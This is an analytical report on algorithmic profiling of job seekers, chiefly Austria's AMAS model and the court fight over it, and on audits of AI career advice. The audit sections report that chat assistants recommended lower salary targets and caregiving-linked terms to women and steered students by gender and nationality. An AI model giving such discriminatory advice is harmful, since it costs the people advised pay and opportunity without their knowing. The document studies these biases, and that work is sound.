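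*A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) used a model of this kind to explain the American market for engineers between 1948 and 1972. *Legal Cobwebs* (Freeman, 1975) applied the same idea to lawyers. Kuehn and Salzman point out that most labour markets don't have such cycles. Engineering is prone to them because the degree is long and has a fixed curriculum, and firms can't easily use other workers while new engineers train.

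*The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) disputes the cobweb model's assumption that students are rather naive. In its model, students choose engineering by comparing the earnings they expect over a career with those in other professions. According to an earlier account of the work, in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, Ryoo and Rosen tested four assumptions: that students look only at current pay, only at past pay, at estimated future pay, or at both past and future pay. The assumption that students are forward-looking fitted the data, and new students were less likely to choose engineering when many others were already enrolled. If these findings are right, enrolment should swing less than the cobweb model implies.

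Both sides agree that students respond strongly to pay. Ryoo and Rosen call enrolment "remarkably sensitive to career prospects". They disagree about whether students judge those prospects by today's salary or by a sensible guess about the future. Participants at the National Academies workshop noted that trends are easier to forecast than changes of direction, and that the data may not reveal a change until years after it happens. A doctorate takes longer than a first degree, so a forecast for future PhDs has more time to go wrong. Employers can shorten the cycle by hiring from abroad. An appendix to a later National Academies report estimates that, since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers can adjust within about a year, which makes the swings quicker and the changes in pay smaller.

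Chat assistants could push students in either direction, though this is an untested inference. An assistant that answers a question about engineering by quoting today's starting salary encourages a school leaver to behave as the cobweb model assumes. Many Americans already ask ChatGPT about pay, and the swings could get larger if its answers replace advice from an older cousin who just failed to find an engineering job. An assistant that also reported how many people had already enrolled would make students behave more like those in Ryoo and Rosen's model.

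The best forecast for an assistant to give would be the stable one, which is still true after people have acted on it. In the example, if students deciding in year 0 all believed a forecast of $70,000 for year 4, 1,400 would enrol and the salary would be $52,000. If they all believed a forecast of $60,000, 1,000 would enrol and the salary would be $60,000. The assistant could find the stable forecast only if it knew how many engineers employers would want in four years, and the workshop participants thought economists could probably never predict a change in that number.

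## Discrimination in scores and in advice

Career systems can discriminate in two ways. A profiling system can score people so that one group gets less support than it needs. A chat assistant or job recommender can steer, which means advising otherwise identical people to pursue different jobs, pay or terms because of the group they seem to belong to. A woman's score can keep her out of a training course that the employment service could have given her. If an assistant suggests that she ask for a low salary, she loses nothing until she does, and she may never learn that the assistant suggested a higher figure to a man with the same CV.

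To judge whether a score discriminates, researchers need to know what support depends on it and which people it misjudges. They can test for steering in advice by sending a system the same request under two identities and comparing the answers.

### How Austria's model sorts job seekers

The best-documented score comes from AMAS, a model that Austria's public employment service, known as AMS, commissioned from a Viennese research firm. AMS started testing it in November 2018, and a dispute over data protection later held up the national launch. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, describe what goes into it:

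- personal details, namely gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments and care duties
- whether the person's occupation belongs to production or to services
- the past four years of work, including how many days the person was employed, how often and how long they were registered with AMS, and which AMS programmes they joined
- the local labour market, which the model sorts into five types by comparing how many people become unemployed with how many start jobs

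AMAS uses these to make two predictions. The short-term one is the chance that someone will do at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. The long-term one is the chance that they will do at least 180 days in the next two years. It sorts people into three groups based on both. AMS set out the support it planned for each group in a letter to Austria's ombud for equal treatment, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019).

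| Group | Who is in it | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Light contact with staff, no long courses |
| Middle | Everyone else | Closer advice from AMS staff |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | A choice between AMS staff and an outside centre with at least twice as much contact, but some expensive programmes only if an adviser expects them to work |

AMAS consists of 96 models, because each of its two predictions has a separate version for each of four kinds of record (complete, young, migrant and patchy) at each of twelve points in a spell of unemployment, from the first day to the 48th month. In every version, people with the same combination of characteristics get the same score. These characteristics do not include motivation or social skills. The main version allows 81,000 combinations, of which about 29,000 occur in practice.

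### What the published coefficients do

Holl and colleagues printed one of the 96 equations, the one for short-term predictions on the first day of unemployment for people with complete records. The equation starts from 0.10 and adds or subtracts a number, called a coefficient, for each characteristic. If the total is *z*, the predicted chance is 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

The starting value of 52% is the chance for an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling. He works in services, has no health impairment or care duties, and lives in the most favourable type of region. He has worked for most of the past four years and never registered with AMS in that time. The table changes one thing about him at a time, except that the row on care duties also changes his sex, because the model counts care duties only for women.

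| Change | Coefficient | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Lives in the least favourable type of region | −0.83 | 33% |

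The public debate in Austria was mostly about gender, but the effects of age and health are about five times as large. They are also crude. The model uses only three age bands, so a man otherwise like the one in the example drops from 49% to 35% on his fiftieth birthday.

A lower score doesn't always mean less support, either. Suppose the man in the example had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. The equation adds 0.65 for that, probably because seasonal workers register often and return to work quickly. His chance becomes 68%, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record gets 65%, so the deduction for being a woman moves her below the cut-off and into the middle group, where AMS planned to offer more support.

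The deduction could make her lose support only at the other cut-off, which depends on the long-term prediction, and Holl and colleagues did not print that equation. But AMS reported in its letter that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two, while older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group. If this is right, the planned rules were a greater threat to older people and refugees than to women.

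### A real disadvantage, and where the money went

AMS defended the coefficients as an accurate reflection of the labour market, arguing that if women and older people find work less often, a model that ignored this would predict less well. It counted care duties only for women on the same grounds, since in its data they affected the later employment of unemployed women but not of unemployed men. AMS also promised more intensive job-search help for people with lower chances. It accepted that indirect unequal treatment was possible in one area, programme funding, and pointed to budgets it had set aside for older, disabled and long-term unemployed people.

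AMS defended the model as capturing the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Researchers from Vienna and the University of Michigan answered in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that its designers had chosen which part of reality to include. The law allows AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but the model uses none of it. An employer's reluctance to hire people over 50 therefore appears in AMAS as a characteristic of the job seekers.

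AMS planned to concentrate its expensive programmes on the middle group because it believed these programmes did little for the other two groups. AMS had cited a policy of spending equally on women and men as a protection, but that policy ended soon after the controversy began. AMS had warned in a letter that women's share of funding might fall below 50% after new instructions from the minister.

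The defence is sound but incomplete. A prediction that reflects a disadvantage can be true, and it can even be a reason to give people more support. To justify giving the low group fewer programmes, AMS needed the separate claim that those programmes work less well for people with poor prospects.

Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested that claim in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. They rebuilt the profiling model and worked out which group each unemployed person would have belonged to between 2014 and 2017. They then compared people who joined one of four kinds of programme with similar people who did not, following both for up to five years.

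| Programme | Where it did more to get people into unsubsidised jobs |
|---|---|
| Hiring subsidies for ordinary employers | Low group |
| Temporary jobs in non-profit projects | Low group |
| Training courses run for AMS | Middle group in percentage points, low group in proportion to people's original chances |
| Grants for courses on the open market | About equal in percentage points, low group in proportion |

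AMS may have believed the opposite because it looked at how many people had jobs after a programme. In an invented example, a subsidy raises employment from 50% to 55% in the middle group and from 10% to 20% in the low group. Afterwards a much larger share of the middle group has jobs, although the subsidy raised employment by twice as many percentage points in the low group.

Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the Austrian trade union federation paid for the study, and both represent workers who might have lost support. The comparison also depends on matching people by their records, which can miss differences in motivation. But the result for training courses partly favours AMS. In a Swiss simulation, Zezulka and Genin similarly found no gain in efficiency from putting the middle group first. AMS's plans seem to have moved away from the evidence. In 2019 it intended to pay larger hiring subsidies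 for people with lower chances, but Eppel and colleagues reported in 2022 that it meant to reserve them largely for the middle group.

### A test on young people in Vienna

AMS reported that at least 80% of people in the high group met the short-term target, and that at least 85% of those in the low group missed the long-term one. It had chosen the cut-offs to reach those rates. The figures cover only people with fairly clear predictions, and they leave out everyone who belonged in the high or low group but was placed in the middle group.

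An outside test produced a much lower figure. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the short-term model for young adults from published coefficients. They applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, with records of who went on to work for 90 days within seven months. They set aside about 200 of them for the final test. AMS's rules keep young people out of the low group, so the model only had to decide who belonged in the high group, which gets less support.

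The model was right 67% of the time. Only about a third of the young people reached 90 days of work, so predicting that nobody would reach it would have been right about as often. Half of the people the model placed in the high group did not find lasting work, whereas Achterhold and colleagues had expected about a quarter based on AMS's documentation. The model identified only 15% of the people who did find lasting work.

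The errors fell unevenly on women and men. The percentages below follow from the differences and ratios that Achterhold and colleagues report.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Worked 90 days within seven months | 39% | 30% |
| Placed in the high group by the model | 21% | 2% |

Women did find work more often than men in this sample, but the model overestimated the difference. Among people who did not find lasting work, the share it wrongly placed in the high group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. Those women would have needed support but been less likely to get it. So the model for young people discriminated by overestimating women's chances, the opposite of what the public debate had led people to fear. Its equation adds 0.20 for women, where the main model's subtracts 0.14, though it also subtracts 1.05 for care duties.

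These figures come from very few people, as the high group in the test must have contained about 17 women and 2 men. The imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Achterhold and colleagues also had to use a simplified version of the model, and they treated having a child as a care duty. They suggest that women may have taken more short-term jobs, which would count as success under the 90-day target without ending their need for help.

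Achterhold and colleagues then tried to correct the bias. One method adjusts the predictions separately for women and men so that the error rates match. It cut the gap in placements from 19 points to 2 and lowered overall accuracy only from 67% to 64%. They regard such losses of accuracy as tolerable. But the method made the errors more equal partly by increasing them. Only 38% of the people then placed in the high group found lasting work, down from 50%, and among people who needed support, the share the model would have passed over rose from 7% to 11%.

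Achterhold and colleagues trained an ordinary model from scratch on the Viennese data, and it did worse than AMAS in this respect, with a 30-point gap between women and men. Replacing AMS's coefficients with newly trained ones would therefore not have solved the problem.

### The same error under a different rule

The Flemish employment service, VDAB, uses a model to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Desiere and Struyven (2021), as summarised by Achterhold and colleagues, found that the model was more likely to wrongly label people as high-risk if they were of non-Belgian origin, disabled or older. A simple rule treated the groups more equally but was less accurate. The inequality also depended heavily on the cut-off for the high-risk label. With a higher cut-off, minority groups made up a smaller share of the people labelled high-risk.

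In Austria, a model that underestimates disabled people's job prospects could put them in the low group and exclude them from a programme. Under a rule that helps the people at highest risk first, the same mistake would give them attention they don't need. This is a milder harm, but it can still waste their time and lower a caseworker's expectations of them. Whether a biased score is discriminatory in practice therefore depends at least as much on the rule for using it as on the model.

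Achterhold and colleagues note that, in German data, models with similar accuracy had very different effects on women and on people without German citizenship. An agency that picks a model because it is slightly more accurate than the others may be choosing, without realising it, which group will bear the errors.

### Steering on job boards

Steering can happen without an agency or a cut-off. Zhang and Kuhn (2024) created fictitious job seekers who differed in gender and recorded which adverts job recommenders showed them. According to *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), the recommenders steered some profiles towards lower-paid jobs, smaller firms and adverts with more gendered language. Much of the effect came from algorithms that matched the content of adverts to the gender on the profile.

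A job board could therefore remove much of this steering by no longer using the gender field to match people with adverts. Some might remain, since a list of past jobs can also suggest whether someone is a woman. A chat assistant has no such field, but it can infer gender from what the user writes, sometimes from a first name alone.

### What four assistants told women to ask for

The negotiation experiments by Born and colleagues are the largest test of this, with 86,000 requests in all. In the first study, the person asking stated their gender, age (35 or 45) and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). Across 6,000 open-ended requests, the AI recommended $2,408 more on average for men.

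The second study, by Born and colleagues, was stricter. They registered their hypotheses in advance, signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, and sent 20,000 requests each to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap was $5,820, ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Without Claude, the average was roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues rightly put more weight on the fact that all four gaps favoured men than on the average.

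Even the smallest gap, $1,594, would leave a woman earning about $18,000 less than a man over ten years if both got the salaries they asked for and then had 3% rises every year. Real negotiations are less predictable, and employers often have a fixed salary range. The models also gave men a wider range to negotiate within. Claude's was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women.

The advice differed on more than pay. In the open-ended study, 80% of the mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement in advice to men. In the second study, each model ranked the same 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. Remote work had an odds ratio of 2.32, where a ratio above 1 means that the models ranked a term higher for women. At that ratio, if remote work had a 50% chance of ranking above a given place on a man's list, it would have about a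 70% chance on a woman's.

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Shares or share options | 0.61 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Help with relocation | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance pay | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 0.75 |

Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. With 80,000 requests, even tiny differences become statistically detectable, so the sizes of the few largest differences are more informative than the count of 24 significant terms. Those few are large enough to change what a candidate raises first.

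### Do the models just predict what women want?

A true statement about a group doesn't settle what to do for the person who asks. This weakens AMS's defence of its coefficients, and it also weakens a similar defence of the assistants, that women may care more about flexibility on average and an adviser who knows this could help by raising it early.

Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination even when the average is accurate. They add that the preferences may also depend on what people know, citing research in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together once the long-term cost in pay was clear.

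The first reply is stronger because a chat assistant, unlike a scoring model, can ask "Do you have caring responsibilities, and how much do they matter to you here?" instead of guessing. The preference argument also does little to explain the salary gap. A woman who wants flexible hours may accept less money in return, but the models gave women lower salary targets without information about whether they wanted flexible hours.

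Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 terms with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The terms the models favoured for women were mostly ones people linked with caregiving (a correlation of −0.71 on their scale, where −1 would be a perfect match). This supports the view that the models absorbed a common stereotype, though it doesn't show whether they did so from the training text or during later fine-tuning.

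Nobody in these experiments received the advice, so the effect on real negotiations is unknown. All the requests were in English and set in the United States. The second study used only stereotypically White names, so it did not test the effect of race. Newer versions of the models may behave differently. The candidates also revealed little about themselves. A woman who opens by saying she wants to become finance director may get advice much closer to a man's, but no one has tested this.

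### Job lists that differ by chance

Keita and colleagues audited CVs from a wider range of occupations. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, acting as recruiters, estimated a salary for each version, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment. Although the models were not advising job seekers, a model that estimates a lower salary for a woman's CV will probably also suggest a lower salary to the woman herself.

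Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior one with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version got the higher average salary, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. These gaps are smaller than the largest one Born and colleagues found, and they come partly from the study's design, because the male CVs used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues separated names from wording on 300 CVs, using four of the models, the male name and pronouns alone raised the salary estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one model acting as a senior recruiter. The masculine wording raised the estimate in every case.

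The job lists are harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini's answers vary even when the request stays the same. An overlap of only two or three titles between its top-five lists is not, by itself, strong evidence of steering. When Keita and colleagues sent the model identical requests twice for eight CVs, the two lists shared only about 3.4 of five titles. Lists for men and women shared about the same number, so in that small check, changing the gender made no detectable difference beyond the model's ordinary variation.

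The caution applies to the main results too, although we can't tell from eight CVs and one model how much of the difference there is noise. It also weakens the earlier hope that personal detail spreads people across occupations, because some of the variety in job lists comes from a model answering the same question differently when asked again.

A consistent difference in one direction would be a more reliable sign of steering, and Keita and colleagues found a small one. The first job listed was managerial more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and the gap was clear in eight of the ten combinations. The difference may reflect leadership phrases in the male CVs, such as "board committee chair", rather than the names.

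Differences by race were much less consistent. Among ordinary recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. In a check on 504 versions, the models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White ones only 8% of the time. The evidence shows that any pattern changes from model to model, not that assistants treat ethnic groups equally.

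### Where the advice sends students

Nationality seems to matter more in advice about where to study. Shailya and colleagues invented 360 students who differed in gender, nationality and economic class, and asked three small open models (versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral) to recommend universities and master's programmes. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom, although the students came from 40 countries.

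The models suggested social sciences and development studies more often to women, engineering and computer science more often to men, and gender studies and social work disproportionately to transgender students. They also suggested more prestigious universities to wealthier students, which could be sensible advice about fees or a barrier for able students who would qualify for a scholarship.

The basic request didn't mention what the student had studied, so gender was one of the few details the models could use. The test is therefore a poor guide to long conversations, though it is more relevant to the short question an undecided school leaver might ask. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and the larger assistants that most people use could do better or worse.

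Crowding extends the harm beyond the individual. If an assistant steers women towards one set of degrees and men towards another, each set fills with people who got the same advice, and the women compete mainly with other women for jobs that may already pay less.

### What scale changes

Suppose an employment service has 1,000 caseworkers, each advising 100 women and 100 men, and 50 of the caseworkers give women worse advice than men. Then 5,000 women get worse advice, and each can ask for another caseworker. If all the caseworkers relied on one system with the same bias, all 100,000 women would get worse advice, and changing caseworkers would not help. Switching to another AI system might not help much either, since all four models that Born and colleagues tested were biased in the same direction.

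This comparison is too favorable to human advisers, because their prejudices aren't independent. If most careers teachers in a country steer girls away from engineering, their advice is correlated even without AI, and the models probably learned their biases from text written in the same society. None of these audits compared the assistants with human advisers answering the same questions. An assistant that halved a widespread human bias would be an improvement, even though everyone would face the same remaining bias.

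Scale also affects who can detect the bias. An employer can compare the terms it offers to women and men, but a job seeker sees only her own conversation. She could ask the assistant again under a man's name, but answers vary so much between requests that she would learn little. Given the gaps that Born and colleagues found, and assuming the answers follow a bell curve, the man's figure would be higher in only 54% to 65% of such comparisons, depending on the model.

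Researchers can easily detect the same gap in an AI assistant's advice because they can question it 80,000 times. Nobody could send 80,000 matched clients to a caseworker, and a caseworker who suspected a test would behave differently. Critics of AMAS could also read its deduction for women in a published equation, whereas a caseworker could make the same deduction privately and leave no record. A company could repeat an audit like Born and colleagues' before each release of its assistant, at little cost, and break the results down by occupation.

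Hedden and Raghavan's point that a single system is easier to fix holds only if the correction works, and obvious corrections sometimes fail. In Keita and colleagues' audit, the recruiter with fairness training narrowed the pay gap in some models and widened it in others. Telling a model to judge by the name alone, while it could still see the whole CV, usually widened the gap. A company that adds an instruction to be fair therefore needs to repeat the audit, because a failed correction will reach everyone who uses the system.

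## The legal dispute over Austria's profiling system

Austria's data protection authority banned the AMAS model in August 2020. Two courts then spent five years on whether AMS, the employment service, had the right to use people's data this way, and whether its caseworkers or the score would in practice decide which of the three groups someone belonged to. The public argument, by contrast, was mostly about how the model treated women.

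### Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An example in the regulation is a website that turns down a loan application with no human involved. The right does not apply if the person explicitly agrees, a contract with them requires the decision, or a law permits it and protects their rights.

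The low group's restricted access to expensive courses was arguably a serious enough effect to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It was less clear whether the decisions were "solely" automated, because AMS planned to give caseworkers the final say. But if a caseworker approves every score without thinking about it, the decision still rests on the score alone.

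### The ban of August 2020

The authority opened its inquiry on its own initiative. Its reasons appear in a later judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). On 16 August 2020 the authority prohibited AMS from using AMAS to assess job seekers as of 1 January 2021, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. AMS had planned to make the system compulsory for its caseworkers on that same day.

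The first reason was that Austrian law lets a public body use personal data only if a statute clearly permits it, and the statutes AMS relied on merely set out its goals and duties. Profiling creates new information about a person, which the data protection authority called "informational added value", and the authority wanted a statute that expressly mentioned this.

The second reason was Article 22. The authority accepted that AMS's internal rules left the final decision to caseworkers. But it argued that these rules did not bind AMS, so nobody could review whether AMS followed them, and that some caseworkers might rely on the score alone. The last point sets a very high standard, because no employer can rule out that an employee will someday copy a score without thinking.

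### The first reversal

AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, two weeks before it was due to start. The court found a legal basis in the act that governs AMS, which lets it process the data listed there when its tasks require this. Because caseworkers already judged people's prospects by weighing the same facts, the court concluded that having a computer do so added no information.

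The court read "solely" in Article 22 literally, as covering only decisions with no human involvement. AMAS would be one source of information for a caseworker. Under a federal guideline, which the court treated as binding throughout AMS, caseworkers were to discuss the calculated prospects with the job seeker, record any disagreement and then decide. AMS had also trained and instructed its staff not to simply adopt the result.

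The authority replied that AMS had shortened its counselling interviews, so caseworkers might well adopt the score routinely. The court declined to examine this because, in its view, the case concerned only whether the system was lawful, and whether AMS prevented staff from misusing it was a separate question.

The weakest step in the ruling is its treatment of working conditions. The court counted the training and the guideline in AMS's favour, as evidence that caseworkers would make the decisions, but set aside the working conditions that might have made both ineffective. Caseworkers with too little time to question a score have little real say in the decision, even if the guideline requires them to make it.

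The German news site netzpolitik.org reported that the system could now go into use nationwide from the spring, but the authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court.

### The SCHUFA judgment

That court waited for the EU Court of Justice to decide a German case about SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to banks. The bank decides whether to lend, so on a narrow reading of Article 22 the agency makes no decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan almost every time the score was poor.

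On 7 December 2023 the EU court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if what the recipient does depends heavily on it. Its main argument was that a narrow reading would leave people without protection. A rejected applicant could ask the bank to explain the score, but the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The agency does know, but under that reading it would not have to explain, because it had made no decision. The court also held that Article 22 is a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

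After this, AMS could no longer win just by showing that a caseworker had the last word. The EU court's main argument fits AMS less well, because AMS would both use the score and know how it worked, so a job seeker would not be sent back and forth between two organisations. The Supreme Administrative Court applied the test anyway. That seems right, since one agency can separate the calculation from the decision on paper as easily as two companies can.

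### The case goes back

The Supreme Administrative Court sided with AMS on the legal basis in its ruling of 21 December 2023, two weeks after the EU judgment. As Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, the court classed helping job seekers as a private-sector activity because AMS uses no coercive powers in that work, so the stricter Austrian rule for public authorities did not apply. Under the GDPR itself, a law need not describe each use of data if it describes the agency's task clearly enough. The court even accepted the use of health data, because AMAS used only data about conditions that limited someone's ability to work.

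On Article 22, the court overturned the lower court's reversal. The score would count as an automated decision if it largely determined which group a job seeker was placed in. Training and instructions might show that caseworkers would not rely on the score alone, but it could still determine the group. The lower court had not established what else caseworkers would consider, how much weight they would give it, or how they were meant to use the score. It now had to establish these facts and hold a hearing.

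The act governing AMS evidently contained no rule that permitted automated decisions. If the score was decisive, AMS would therefore have needed some other legal basis, and the lower court had not looked for one.

The court attached a condition to treating the AMAS score as an automated decision and left the lower court to establish whether AMS met it. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco therefore go too far when they present the ruling as a finding that the score was an automated decision.

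### The ruling of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided for AMS a second time. The fullest account comes from PPC Land, a trade publication for the marketing industry. This time the court described in detail how caseworkers were to use the score:

- They always interviewed the job seeker before settling on an assessment.
- Their training told them to look for things the model left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications. AMAS distinguished only three levels of education.
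- They could see an explanation of each classification, and each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful one.
- They had to change the result if they disagreed with it, and the software could not reverse the change.
- AMS kept track of these changes, so managers could step in if a caseworker accepted every score.
- Job seekers could complain to an ombudsman in each office.

The authority relied on expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own discretion. The court saw no indication that AMS's caseworkers would do so, given the instructions and controls. It concluded that their involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", which set AMAS apart from the SCHUFA score.

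Neither side's evidence settles the question. The authority's reports were about people in general, and it seems to have had no evidence of what AMS's own caseworkers did. AMS's evidence was far more specific, but it was about the system's design, which let caseworkers overrule the score. The banks in the SCHUFA case could also overrule the score and hardly ever did. PPC Land also doesn't report how long the interviews lasted, although the authority had raised the issue five years earlier.

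The best evidence would have been a count of how often caseworkers changed the score during the pilot. The tracking that AMS described could have supplied that count, which made it the strongest of the safeguards. But AMS had by then deleted its AMAS data, presumably including any such record. The court's conclusion is reasonable given the remaining evidence, but in effect it found only that the system was designed to leave the decision to caseworkers. It is still unknown whether they would have made the decision themselves in practice.

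The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), by the EU agency Eurofound. Eurofound adds that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, but the tool was no longer available by then.

### Was AMAS ever in full operation?

It was not. Caseworkers used it in a voluntary pilot from late 2018, and the compulsory nationwide use planned for January 2021 never began.

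VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, explained after the 2025 ruling that he had understood the ban to cover storing the data as well as using it. He put the value of the lost work at about €2.5 million. AMS will not revive the system, because too much time has passed and it would now probably use AI instead of the old regression equations.

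PPC Land reports that AMS kept the voluntary pilot going until the courts settled the matter, but that is hard to reconcile with Kopf's account. If AMS deleted everything in the autumn, it had nothing left to launch when it won its first case that December. This probably explains why AMS did not use the ruling, which stood for three years.

The deletion also came before the ban was due to take effect. A short court order allowing AMS to keep the data without using it until the first ruling would have protected job seekers just as well and preserved the evidence that the courts later needed.

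### How well the oversight worked

The authority was quick once it started, but the courts were not.

| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot begins | November 2018 | |
| Authority opens its inquiry | March 2020 | 16 months |
| Ban | August 2020 | 5 months |
| First reversal | December 2020 | 4 months |
| Supreme Administrative Court sends the case back | December 2023 | 36 months |
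| Final ruling for AMS | September 2025 | 20 months |

Part of the long delay came from waiting for the EU court, which received the SCHUFA question only in October 2021. If AMS had kept its software and launched it after the first reversal, AMAS would have been in its fifth year of compulsory use by the time a court established how caseworkers were meant to use it. The ban worked because it came before the launch and AMS responded by deleting the data.

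The ban protected people, although it's hard to say how many or from how much harm. According to PPC Land, the low group would have kept access to 90% to 95% of support measures but not to the expensive specialised courses. Eppel and colleagues found that several programmes brought the most benefit to people with the poorest prospects, so some of the people the ban kept out of the low group were probably better off.

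The ban may have hurt other jobseekers, since AMS had also planned to give the low group closer contact with advisers and the middle group more of the expensive programmes. Caseworkers went on judging people's prospects without AMAS, and the ban did not make those judgements fairer. It also came too late for anyone caseworkers had scored during the pilot.

The authority's ban on AMAS gave people some protection, but it rested on an argument that the courts finally rejected. If AMS was right about the law, as the 2025 ruling holds, the authority stopped a lawful system. The ban may still have been good for the people AMAS would have scored low, but any benefit was luck, because the authority did not ban AMAS for misjudging them.

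### Discrimination and the labour market

No court appears to have decided whether AMAS discriminated. The EU court's SCHUFA judgment, which the Supreme Administrative Court quoted at length, mentions discrimination only as a risk of profiling and as something that a law permitting automated decisions must guard against. The Austrian courts would have considered that safeguard only if they had first found that the score was an automated decision. PPC Land reports that the court rejected the authority's concerns about bias, but this meant caseworkers' unconscious tendency to follow the score and had nothing to do with sex or age.

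This is partly because the courts were reviewing the reasons the authority had given for its ban. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court held that it could not look beyond them, and in 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court dismissed an argument based on data minimisation, the principle of using no more data than necessary, because the ban had not relied on it. The authority had not based the ban on discrimination either, so the courts had no need to rule on it. The grounds the authority chose in August 2020 therefore limited what anybody examined over the next five years.

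The labour market as a whole came up only as a justification for using personal data. The courts accepted that matching people with jobs efficiently is in the public interest and that AMS could use such data to do it. Nobody had to prove that AMAS would make the matching more efficient, because that was not in dispute.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals from certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but a system can respect that right in every case and still treat a group badly. In an invented example, a model wrongly puts 200 of 1,000 older people and 100 of 1,000 younger people in the low group. Conscientious caseworkers interview everyone and correct half of the mistakes in each age group. That leaves 100 older people and 50 younger people wrongly in the low group, so older people are still twice as likely to be misjudged, even though a human made every decision.

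Individual rights do little to reveal such a pattern. Eva, the 52-year-old warehouse worker in the earlier example, could contest her score and win. That would change her record but not the equation, so the next person like her would get the same low score. She also could not learn from her own file that the model was wrong more often about people her age. Finding that out requires the records of hundreds of people, including what happened to them afterwards. Achterhold and colleagues found the model's errors for young adults this way.

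People harmed by crowding have even weaker grounds for a legal challenge. Suppose AMS sends 300 people on a care work course in a town with 100 care vacancies. Each decision may be careful, lawful and made by a human. A care worker who has never registered with AMS now has 300 new competitors, but she has nothing to contest because AMS has made no decision about her and may hold no data on her. Better human review wouldn't help her either, because each placement looks sensible on its own.

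Authorities can enforce data protection law on behalf of everyone. The Austrian authority did this when it started the case itself and banned the system for the whole country. An authority could also try to rely more on the GDPR's requirement that organisations process data fairly, or on its preamble, under which those who profile people should prevent discriminatory effects. That might cover errors that fall mainly on one group, but it is much harder to see how it could protect a person whose data nobody used.

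Chat assistants probably fall further outside Article 22 than AMAS did. Even on the EU court's wide reading, the rule concerns a score that leads someone else, such as a bank or a caseworker, to act. If an employment service showed its caseworkers an assistant's recommendation for each client, the same legal questions could arise again. But a student who asks an assistant which degree to take and then enrols has made the decision herself, and it would make no legal difference that the assistant had recommended the same degree to a hundred thousand others.

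## How caseworkers, auditors and regulators checked these systems

Austria's courts accepted that caseworkers would check the score themselves, although nobody could show the judges how often they had done so. Poland's labour ministry did keep count, and found that job centre staff changed the computer's result in 0.58% of cases.

### Why Polish staff rarely disagreed

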